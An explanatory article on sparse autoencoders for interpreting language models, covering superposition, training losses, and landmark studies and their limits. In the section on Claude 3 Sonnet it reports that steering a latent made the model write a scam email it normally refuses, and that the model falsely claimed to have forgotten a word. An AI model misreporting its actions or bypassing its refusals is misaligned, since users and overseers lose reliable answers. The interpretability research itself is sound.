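# Sparse autoencoder features: from the optimism of 2023 to the negative results of 2025

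## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Many of the units seem to respond to something a person can name, such as legal terminology. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into parts people can understand. It became popular after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to language models. Researchers have since compared it with older, simpler methods on practical tasks, and they disagree about what the results mean.

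A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the activation. This is a long list of numbers that holds the results of the computation so far. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the activation passed between layers has 2,304 numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

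In some layers, each number in such a list is the output of one neuron. Neurons in language models rarely have a single clear meaning, so it is hard to interpret the list one number at a time. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron would respond to only one kind of input, such as Korean text.

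### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed an explanation, already suggested by others, for why a network would mix Korean with citations. It assumes that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and that a token's activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that language models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store far more features than they have dimensions.

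Superposition causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and one of them is active with strength t. Reading the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing the negative readings with zero recovers all three feature values exactly, even though the activation has only two dimensions. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

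So the scheme helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks trained to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

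Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because they can arise without it. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, rotating them together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The features still don't overlap, and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with a single on-off neuron and four contexts that never occur together, each with a different correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

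Still, if the hypothesis is roughly right, researchers can look for a set of directions that outnumber the dimensions, with only a few in use on any one token. An SAE can supply such a set, whereas principal component analysis, the standard way of finding the main directions in data, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An autoencoder is a network whose training target is its own input. The ordinary kind squeezes the input through a narrow middle layer. In an SAE the middle layer is much wider than the input, and the constraint is that few of its units may be active at once. Each unit is a latent. For an activation x, the encoder computes the latents' strengths z, and the decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂:

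z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns most latents off. Each latent has a row in E, which determines when it is on, and a column in D, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The reconstruction x̂ is c plus z₁ times the first direction, plus z₂ times the second, and so on, with only the few latents that are on contributing. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues publicly released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and about a million latents and was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text.

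Training adjusts the matrices to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the M latents' strengths (the L1 norm), and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Training requires no labels. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the directions in D must all have length 1, since otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

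The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking strengths that were correct. If a latent should have strength 3 and λ is 0.2, the loss is smallest at a strength of 2.9. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep the K strongest latents on each token and zero the others. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

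L0 is the number of features active on a token, averaged over tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser description. Researchers usually report it with explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a network that always returns the mean activation. Researchers plot the two measures against each other because raising the sparsity penalty λ lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse.

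Neither L0 nor explained variance measures whether the latents are the right ones. L0 may not match the number of features the model itself is using, and explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model's output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE has a latent for every possible activation. It could activate exactly one latent per token and reconstruct every activation perfectly without finding any structure.

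### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2.12, 2.12), and the SAE has three directions of length 1 available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707). It can rebuild the activation using the first two at strength 2.12 each, or the diagonal alone at strength 3.0, since 3.0 × 0.707 is 2.12. The reconstruction error is the same either way, but the penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, is 4.24 for the first two directions and 3.0 for the diagonal. Training therefore pushes towards the diagonal.

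That arithmetic doesn't depend on what the model stores. Suppose the model really has two features, "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and the text often mentions blue squares. The diagonal latent still gives a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead, but this also favours the diagonal, which needs one active latent rather than two. The two features don't have to be equally strong either. An activation of (3, 1) has an L1 penalty of 4 with the two separate directions, and 3.41 with the diagonal latent plus a second latent along (1, 0).

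There is a pull the other way. A blue circle gives the activation (2.12, 0), and the best the diagonal can do with it is (1.06, 1.06), a squared error of about 2.25. An SAE with room for three latents would therefore do best to learn all three, and simple encoder weights are enough:

- the "blue" latent computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- the "square" latent computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- the "blue square" latent computes ReLU(1.415(x₁ + x₂) − 3)

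On a blue circle these come to 2.12, 0 and 0, and on a blue square they come to 0, 0 and 3.0. The reconstruction is exact in both cases and the penalty is as low as possible. These values also mean that the latent anyone would label "blue" is inactive whenever the blue object is a square.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a slightly larger version of the same example. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents and use two per object, while a larger one might learn nine, one for every combination, and use one per object. The larger one is sparser by the measure used in the loss. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, adds that when latents are scarce, a common combination can take the latent that a rare concept would otherwise have had. This happens when a latent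 for the common pair reduces the sparsity penalty by more than it increases the error on the few tokens where the rare concept appears.

### Latents and features

In the example, the SAE has a latent for blue squares, but the model has no such feature. Early papers, including Bricken and colleagues', used "feature" for both. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately switched to "latent" for the SAE's units, each of which has an encoder row and a decoder direction that anyone can look up. The distinction matters because a feature is something the language model is supposed to represent, and whether any given latent matches one is an open question. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of them probably overlap.

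"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input; any property of the input that a human can understand; and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, which they admitted was slightly circular, because the first includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" and the second excludes anything a model might have discovered that people haven't. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the hope behind SAEs is that good reconstruction and sparsity together will make the learned directions line up with the model's own. The loss can't include a term for this alignment because nobody has a list of the true directions to compare against.

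### Three jobs and their rivals

Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour predictably. In practice, a latent can be used for three tasks, each of which already had a standard method.

An SAE can be used as a detector. A researcher finds a latent that fires on, say, requests for help with a crime, and sets an alarm for when its strength passes a threshold. The alternative is a linear probe, an idea that dates back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To train one, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, labels them, and fits one weight per number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. A probe needs labels for training, whereas an SAE takes a lot of compute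 to train but needs labels only afterwards, to pick out the right latent. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activation, but as Shi and colleagues stress, the model may not use it, and the same caution applies to a latent.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on the alarm threshold, but it can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful,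 and a threshold catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. The detector can have an AUROC well above 0.9 and still raise more than fifty false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

The second use is steering, where the researcher adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation while the model runs. This should shift the output towards the latent's concept. The alternatives to steering are prompting (writing the instruction into the input) and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour).

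The third job is removal. Subtracting a latent's contribution from the activation, or holding its strength at zero or below, should suppress the concept. Standard unlearning methods pursue the same goal by training the model further, changing its weights to make its answers worse on one subject, such as biological weapons, while trying to preserve everything else. Both removal and steering need two scores, one for the intended effect and one for damage elsewhere.

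The blue squares cause problems for all three uses. The "blue" latent fails to detect any blue square. Steering with the diagonal direction adds squareness along with blueness. Zeroing the "blue" latent leaves blue squares unchanged, while zeroing the "blue square" latent turns (2.12, 2.12) into (0, 0), which removes the shape as well as the colour. Finding out how often real SAEs behave like this requires experiments.

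### Proxy metrics and downstream tasks

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured number to judge whether an SAE was working, like the test loss used for most neural networks, but found none that satisfied them. Nearly a year later, Lieberum and colleagues reported that there was still no consensus on one. Researchers instead relied on proxy metrics, such as explained variance at a given L0, the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, or how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. These are easy enough to compute that a team can improve them week by week.

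A downstream task is one that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as catching harmful requests or making a model forget how to build a weapon. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs need to be shown useful on such tasks. Since the true features are unknown, they reason, an SAE that has found them should help with some real task that is hard to fake, and should help more than the existing method does. The baseline, the simpler or standard method in the comparison, therefore matters as much as the SAE's own score. For example, an SAE-based detector with an AUROC of 0.95 is not evidence for the usefulness of SAEs if a linear probe on the same activations reaches 0.97.

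Shi and colleagues point out that comparing methods on an application measures their performance on that application, and doesn't by itself show whether a particular latent matches a feature of the model. A latent that correctly captured the model's own concept might still lose to a probe fitted to exactly the distinction being tested.

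## Inspecting the features: ratings, explanations and demonstrations

The first researchers to train SAEs had no list of true features to compare against, so they judged SAEs mainly by inspection. They read the text on which a latent fired, tried to describe the pattern, and turned the latent up or down to see whether the output changed to match the description. Between late 2022 and August 2024, they went from applying SAEs to artificial data to applying them to some of the largest models then in use.

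### A first test on artificial data

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They began with artificial data because they could know its true features. They picked twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and made each "activation" by adding up a few of them at different strengths. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The SAE was trained only on the sums. To score it, the researchers found the latent whose direction was most similar to each true direction, then averaged the similarities.

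The SAE recovered nearly all the true directions when the sparsity penalty was within a roughly tenfold range, even with up to eight times as many latents as true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. That did happen when they set the penalty too low.

For a real model, one alternative sign of success Conjecture tried was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, since SAEs that find the right features should agree, while those that don't can differ in many ways. On the artificial data, agreement was highest at the right settings. On a small six-layer language model, SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and Conjecture could not tell whether any of them had found the model's features. Conjecture also warned that, for the largest models, the method might cost more than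 training the model itself.

Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the language-model SAEs were undertrained. He also thought SAEs in general probably don't learn the features that matter most to how the network functions, since a direction can be easy to separate out in the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

### Descriptions written by a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, measured how readable latents were. They used automated interpretation, which OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on each token in new passages. The latent's score is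 the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, so 1 means that the description predicts the latent perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help.

Individual latents had modest scores. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five from one SAE, in arbitrary order. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. They claimed that latents scored better on average than the alternatives. For Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, they compared 150 latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the individual numbers in the activation, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

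The latents scored clearly higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, or that the scoring might be the problem. The describing model receives only the text that makes a latent fire, but a late latent may be best explained by its effect on the output.

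Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out another weakness of automated interpretation in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024). A description scores well if it covers the cases where a latent fires, with little penalty for also covering cases where it doesn't. One unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and a description that predicted firing on every "stop" still scored well. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grew and latents became more specific. Checking properly for overbroad descriptions with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used a much cruder method that describes a latent as a set of word patterns with wildcards.

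### Ratings by a person

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their results in October 2023. They studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, and concentrated on one SAE with 4,096 latents. They excluded from the ratings 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

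"Towards Monosemanticity" treats human judgment as more trustworthy than any of its metrics. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Each score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the unit's effect on the model's predictions. He scored examples from bands covering the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when a rater sees only the passages that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median band for a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

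The gap is large, but it comes from a single rater, who was also an author, scoring 412 bands from 162 units. Latents also did better than neurons in two larger automated tests. In the first, Claude wrote descriptions of the units and predicted how strongly they would activate, and it did significantly better for latents. In the second, Claude used a description of a unit to judge whether that unit made a given token more likely to come next. It averaged 74 percent for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

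The team also examined a few latents closely. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which one latent fired. That share rose from 25 percent when the latent was barely active to 98 percent when it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved similarly. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed from the first only in its random starting point, had a closely matching latent (the correlation between their activation strengths was 0.91).

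Bricken and colleagues worried that the latents might reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned. They therefore shuffled the model's weights at random and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents each fired on a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later made this kind of control look less reassuring, because it found broadly similar quality scores for SAEs from random and trained models.

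Bricken and colleagues felt least able to answer the question of how much of the layer the latents accounted for. When they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. An SAE with 131,072 latents kept 94.5 percent. They warned that such percentages can mislead, because they expected each further gain to require more latents than the last.

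### A production model

Many people doubted that the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial chatbot. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 12 million latents were in use. The other 65 percent were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

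One latent fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another fired on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. There were also latents for flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength.

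To measure how specific a latent was, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages on which it fired, from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). They did this for four latents, chosen because they were easy to describe. The strongest activations all matched the descriptions closely, and the weaker ones matched less well. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons using automated interpretation, and the latents again did significantly better.

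They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, because they had no good way to produce an unbiased sample of text about the concept. Sensitivity matters to anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent for scam emails could score 3 on every passage where it fires and still miss most scam emails.

The set of latents was also incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents. This matters for safety, because some of the things people most want to detect are rare. The team also noted, though, that an SAE can represent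 a rare concept by combining several latents, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and other demonstrations

The paper's best-known result came from steering. While Sonnet was running, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed strength in ordinary text, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

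Other latents gave equally vivid results. Turning up the programming-error latent made Sonnet produce a false error message for correct code. Setting it below zero made the model overlook a real bug and give the output that the code would have produced without it. Turning up the flattery latent made the model effusively praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", and turning up the scam-email latent made it write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

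One demonstration was closer to a safety application. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they held that latent at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. They had not set out to find an inner-conflict latent, and they counted this as an advantage of SAEs, because researchers need not guess in advance which concepts will matter.

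These demonstrations are good evidence that a latent's direction influences the output in the way its description suggests. They are much weaker evidence about what the model does in normal use, where the bridge latent never gets near ten times its usual maximum. They are also single examples that the team chose to show, and the paper doesn't report how often such steering worked across many latents or how much it damaged the model's other abilities.

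Removing a latent at its natural strength gives better evidence of its role in normal use. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off the active latents one at a time. The five that most supported the answer "Sacramento" were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. Together they look very much like a chain of reasoning. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the sentence and the California latent the 97th, so anyone who read only the most active latents would have missed them. The team called the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and said that the method turned up no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

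Templeton and colleagues were cautious about the safety implications of their latents. They found it unsurprising that a model trained on a large part of the written record had latents for betrayal and killer robots, since that record contains many stories about both. A latent for deception doesn't show that a model deceives. They also said that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly so.

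### Early comparisons on tasks

Three of the papers did compare latents with another method at a particular job, though none of them used a strong rival.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how precisely they could locate one small behaviour using latents. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on sentences like this and on copies with Bob changed to another name, such as Vanessa. Then they replaced latents' strengths in the first run with those from the second, a few at a time, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the second sentence. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to get equally close. This is an advantage for someone studying how a model works, but principal component analysis was the only established method in the comparison, and few people outside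 interpretability need to make this kind of edit.

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with linear probes for a handful of concepts. They built each probe by subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, using the same examples they had used to find the latent, often just one or a few prompts. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most, and steering with them usually failed, even where steering with the latent had worked.

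So latents were better than probes when examples were very scarce, but anyone building a detector could use more than a few prompts. The comparison also judged probes by how readable they were and how well they steered, not by how accurately they detected anything. Templeton and colleagues said that the result didn't count against probes in general, and that it "remains to be seen" whether the advantage would matter in practice. Their main argument for SAEs was that one training run yields millions of directions, while a probe may need a new dataset for every concept.

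Gao and colleagues came closest to a standard test of detection. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and smaller SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small, an old open model. They collected 61 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. For each dataset, they fitted a separate classifier to each latent and kept the best one. The best latent classified texts better than the best single number in the activation, by a wide margin for GPT-2 small.

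An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and superposition implies that no single one should correspond to a concept. Gao and colleagues ran the test to compare SAEs with one another, as a quick check on whether they contained some expected features, so the baseline hardly mattered. But for someone who wants to classify text, the test leaves out the obvious alternative, a linear probe, which uses all 768 numbers at once.

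### Better reconstruction at the same sparsity

Ratings and demonstrations are slow. Jermyn scored a few hundred bands out of thousands of latents. Bricken and colleagues considered a more thorough automated test. A language model would predict every latent's strength from its description, and they would then check how well the original model ran on those predictions. They estimated that a straightforward version for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one 4,096-token passage.

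Reconstruction error and L0 take almost no effort to measure by comparison, and they change predictably. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more compute, so they could treat SAE design as an ordinary machine-learning problem and calculate how many latents to train and for how long. They called the loss "a useful proxy" but had little confidence that it was the best one.

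Researchers also wanted to fix known faults, such as the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they tried Gated SAEs, introduced in 2024, which use one calculation to decide which latents are on and another to decide how strong they are. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, TopK's trade-off was clearly better than the original design's and about the same as Gated's. Gao and colleagues also reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent in the GPT-4 SAE. Without countermeasures, it had reached 90 percent in some of their experiments.

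The choice of scale could make a reconstruction look better than it was. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's output, it scored 98.2 percent on the usual measure, which compares the rise in prediction error with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the activations at that point ruins the model's predictions. They proposed measuring instead the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place, which was about 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

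Some of the gains carried over to other measures. TopK latents generally did better than those of the original design on the 61 datasets, and simple word patterns captured more of the cases in which they fired. But Lieberum and colleagues reproduced a study in which human raters found latents from three later designs, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, about equally interpretable. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on Gemma 2 9B. Automated interpretation gave a similar result. JumpReLU was chosen for Gemma Scope because of its slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but this advantage had no visible effect on interpretability.

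Gao and colleagues wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications, not to improve this trade-off. They listed steering and anomaly detection among the applications still to study.

### Gemma Scope

Until August 2024, the largest SAEs belonged to companies that kept the underlying models private. That month, the main Gemma Scope release provided more than 400 SAEs for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, covering every layer and several points within each layer. Few university groups could have afforded the training, which took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

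Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity, the effect on the model's prediction error, and readability. Measured by prediction error, SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the version tuned for conversation. Of the kinds of text they tried, the SAEs did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English.

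The Gemma Scope paper did not test a practical task, but its list of open problems included whether SAEs could detect or fix jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and how steering with latents compared with existing methods. The heading called for comparisons with "fair baselines". Because anyone could download Gemma Scope, researchers outside the large companies could now run such tests, and the main results followed over the next year.

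### What readable latents establish

The best-supported finding in these papers is that latents are easier to describe than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found this in a tiny model and Templeton and colleagues in a commercial one, using a human rater and two generations of Claude. But neurons are a weak baseline, because if superposition is right they should be hard to interpret, and many other sets of directions might do better. Only Cunningham and colleagues tried more serious alternatives, and one of those, ICA, matched the latents by the fourth layer.

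An interpretable latent can also miss cases that fit its description. In a random sample of text, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different latent fired instead. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired only on apostrophes, but other latents fired on those in "don't" and "I'll". A rater who saw only the examples that activate the "blue" latent would not notice that it fails to fire on blue squares, because every example would be blue.

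Latents' effects on the output are better evidence that they play a part in how the model works. As Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE is trained without any information about what the later parts of the model do with an activation. If a latent that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic more likely to come next, SAE training can't have produced that match. The model must be using the latent's direction, or something close to it.

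But a latent can pass every test in this section without being one of the model's own units. Suppose again that a model stores "blue" and "square" separately and an SAE has learned one latent for the pair. A rater would correctly describe that latent as "blue squares", and turning it up would make the model write about blue squares. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs raise the same problem with real concepts. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco. The next had two and the largest had eleven, all closely related and more specific than that one. Inspection can show that each latent is readable, but not which of the three SAEs, if any, divides the subject as Claude does.

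## Tests with known answers and random controls

Researchers can test an SAE more strictly when they already know some of what the model represents. From 2024 on, several groups did this with board games, simple sentences about people and cities, and spelling. Others used random controls, in which they trained SAEs on untrained networks or left parts of the SAEs random, and checked whether the usual scores fell.

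### Board games

A language model trained on chess transcripts receives only lists of moves, but it has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves. Earlier work showed that linear probes can recover the board from such a model's activations. Researchers therefore have a list of concepts that the model almost certainly represents, such as a knight on f3, and can check which of them an SAE finds.

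Early attempts found latents for few of the known board-state features. *Research Report*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found latents for 9 of 180 such features in a model trained on the game Othello. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes earlier work that found accurate latents for 33 of Othello's 192 square states (64 squares, each black, white or empty).

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. Both measures use F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). For coverage, they found the single latent that best detects each piece on each square, then averaged the F1 scores. Board reconstruction combines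 latents. They kept every latent that was at least 95 percent precise for some piece and square, predicted that the piece was there whenever any such latent fired, and scored the resulting board.

The table gives the best results for each method. As a control, Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on versions of the models with random weights.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
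|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs had clearly picked up something that the models learned in training, since the random models gave almost nothing. But few latents represented a single piece on a single square. A latent with a precision of 0.95 that catches 30 percent of cases has an F1 of 0.46, close to the average coverage. Many such latents can together recover most of the board, because several can each cover some of the positions with, for example, a knight on f3. This helps to explain the poor early results, which came from looking for a single accurate latent per square state.

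The board scores also showed differences that the usual proxy metrics did not. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on L0 and on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary language. The researchers chose the concepts, and an SAE might divide the game into other sensible ones. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more latents were active at once in an Othello model than is usual in language models. Not everyone took the probes' higher scores as decisive. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), another study of Othello, concluded that SAEs gave more insight into how the model combines features, while probes mainly detected features useful for classification.

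### Names and cities

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences similar to Cunningham and colleagues' example about Alice and Bob. In one, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had analysed in detail how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. According to that analysis, the model represents the name that appears once, the name that is repeated, and which of the two comes first.

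Makelov and colleagues first built a set of directions by hand. For each possible value, such as "the single name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Three of these directions were enough to approximate an activation well. To change Mary to another name, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for the new name. More than 80 percent of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence containing the new name. These activations therefore have a short, accurate description that an SAE could in principle find.

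Makelov and colleagues then tried the same edits with SAEs. To avoid assuming that latents would match the three human concepts, they used a search algorithm to pick the few latents that brought the activation closest to the target. With SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, changing up to six latents could switch the order of the names and, to a small extent, the single name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes, and by then the edit had often replaced most of the reconstruction. Yet both kinds of SAE had many latents that were easy to interpret. The SAEs had not been tuned exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might have performed better.

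They also found a failure they called feature occlusion. In one component of the model, both names affect the output about equally, but the directions for the single name are slightly longer. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned many latents for the single name and few for the repeated one. When the researchers shortened the single name's directions, latents for the repeated name began to appear. An SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so a small difference in size can determine which of two equally important concepts gets latents.

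Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether latents could separate two facts about a city, its country and its continent. A successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, or in Asia but still in France. They used 40 cities that the model knew and trained a mask to choose which latents to copy from one city's activation to another's. The score averages how often the model gives the intended country and how often it gives the intended continent after the edit.

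The test covered four public SAEs. When the target was the country, the best one, from OpenAI, scored 73 in an early layer and 70 in a middle layer. Copying individual numbers in the activation ("neurons") scored 71 and 73. The other three SAEs scored from 43 to 64 in the same two layers and did worse than neurons in every layer tested. A method that learns directions for the two facts from labelled examples scored 94 in both layers, so the model stores the facts separately enough for a clean edit.

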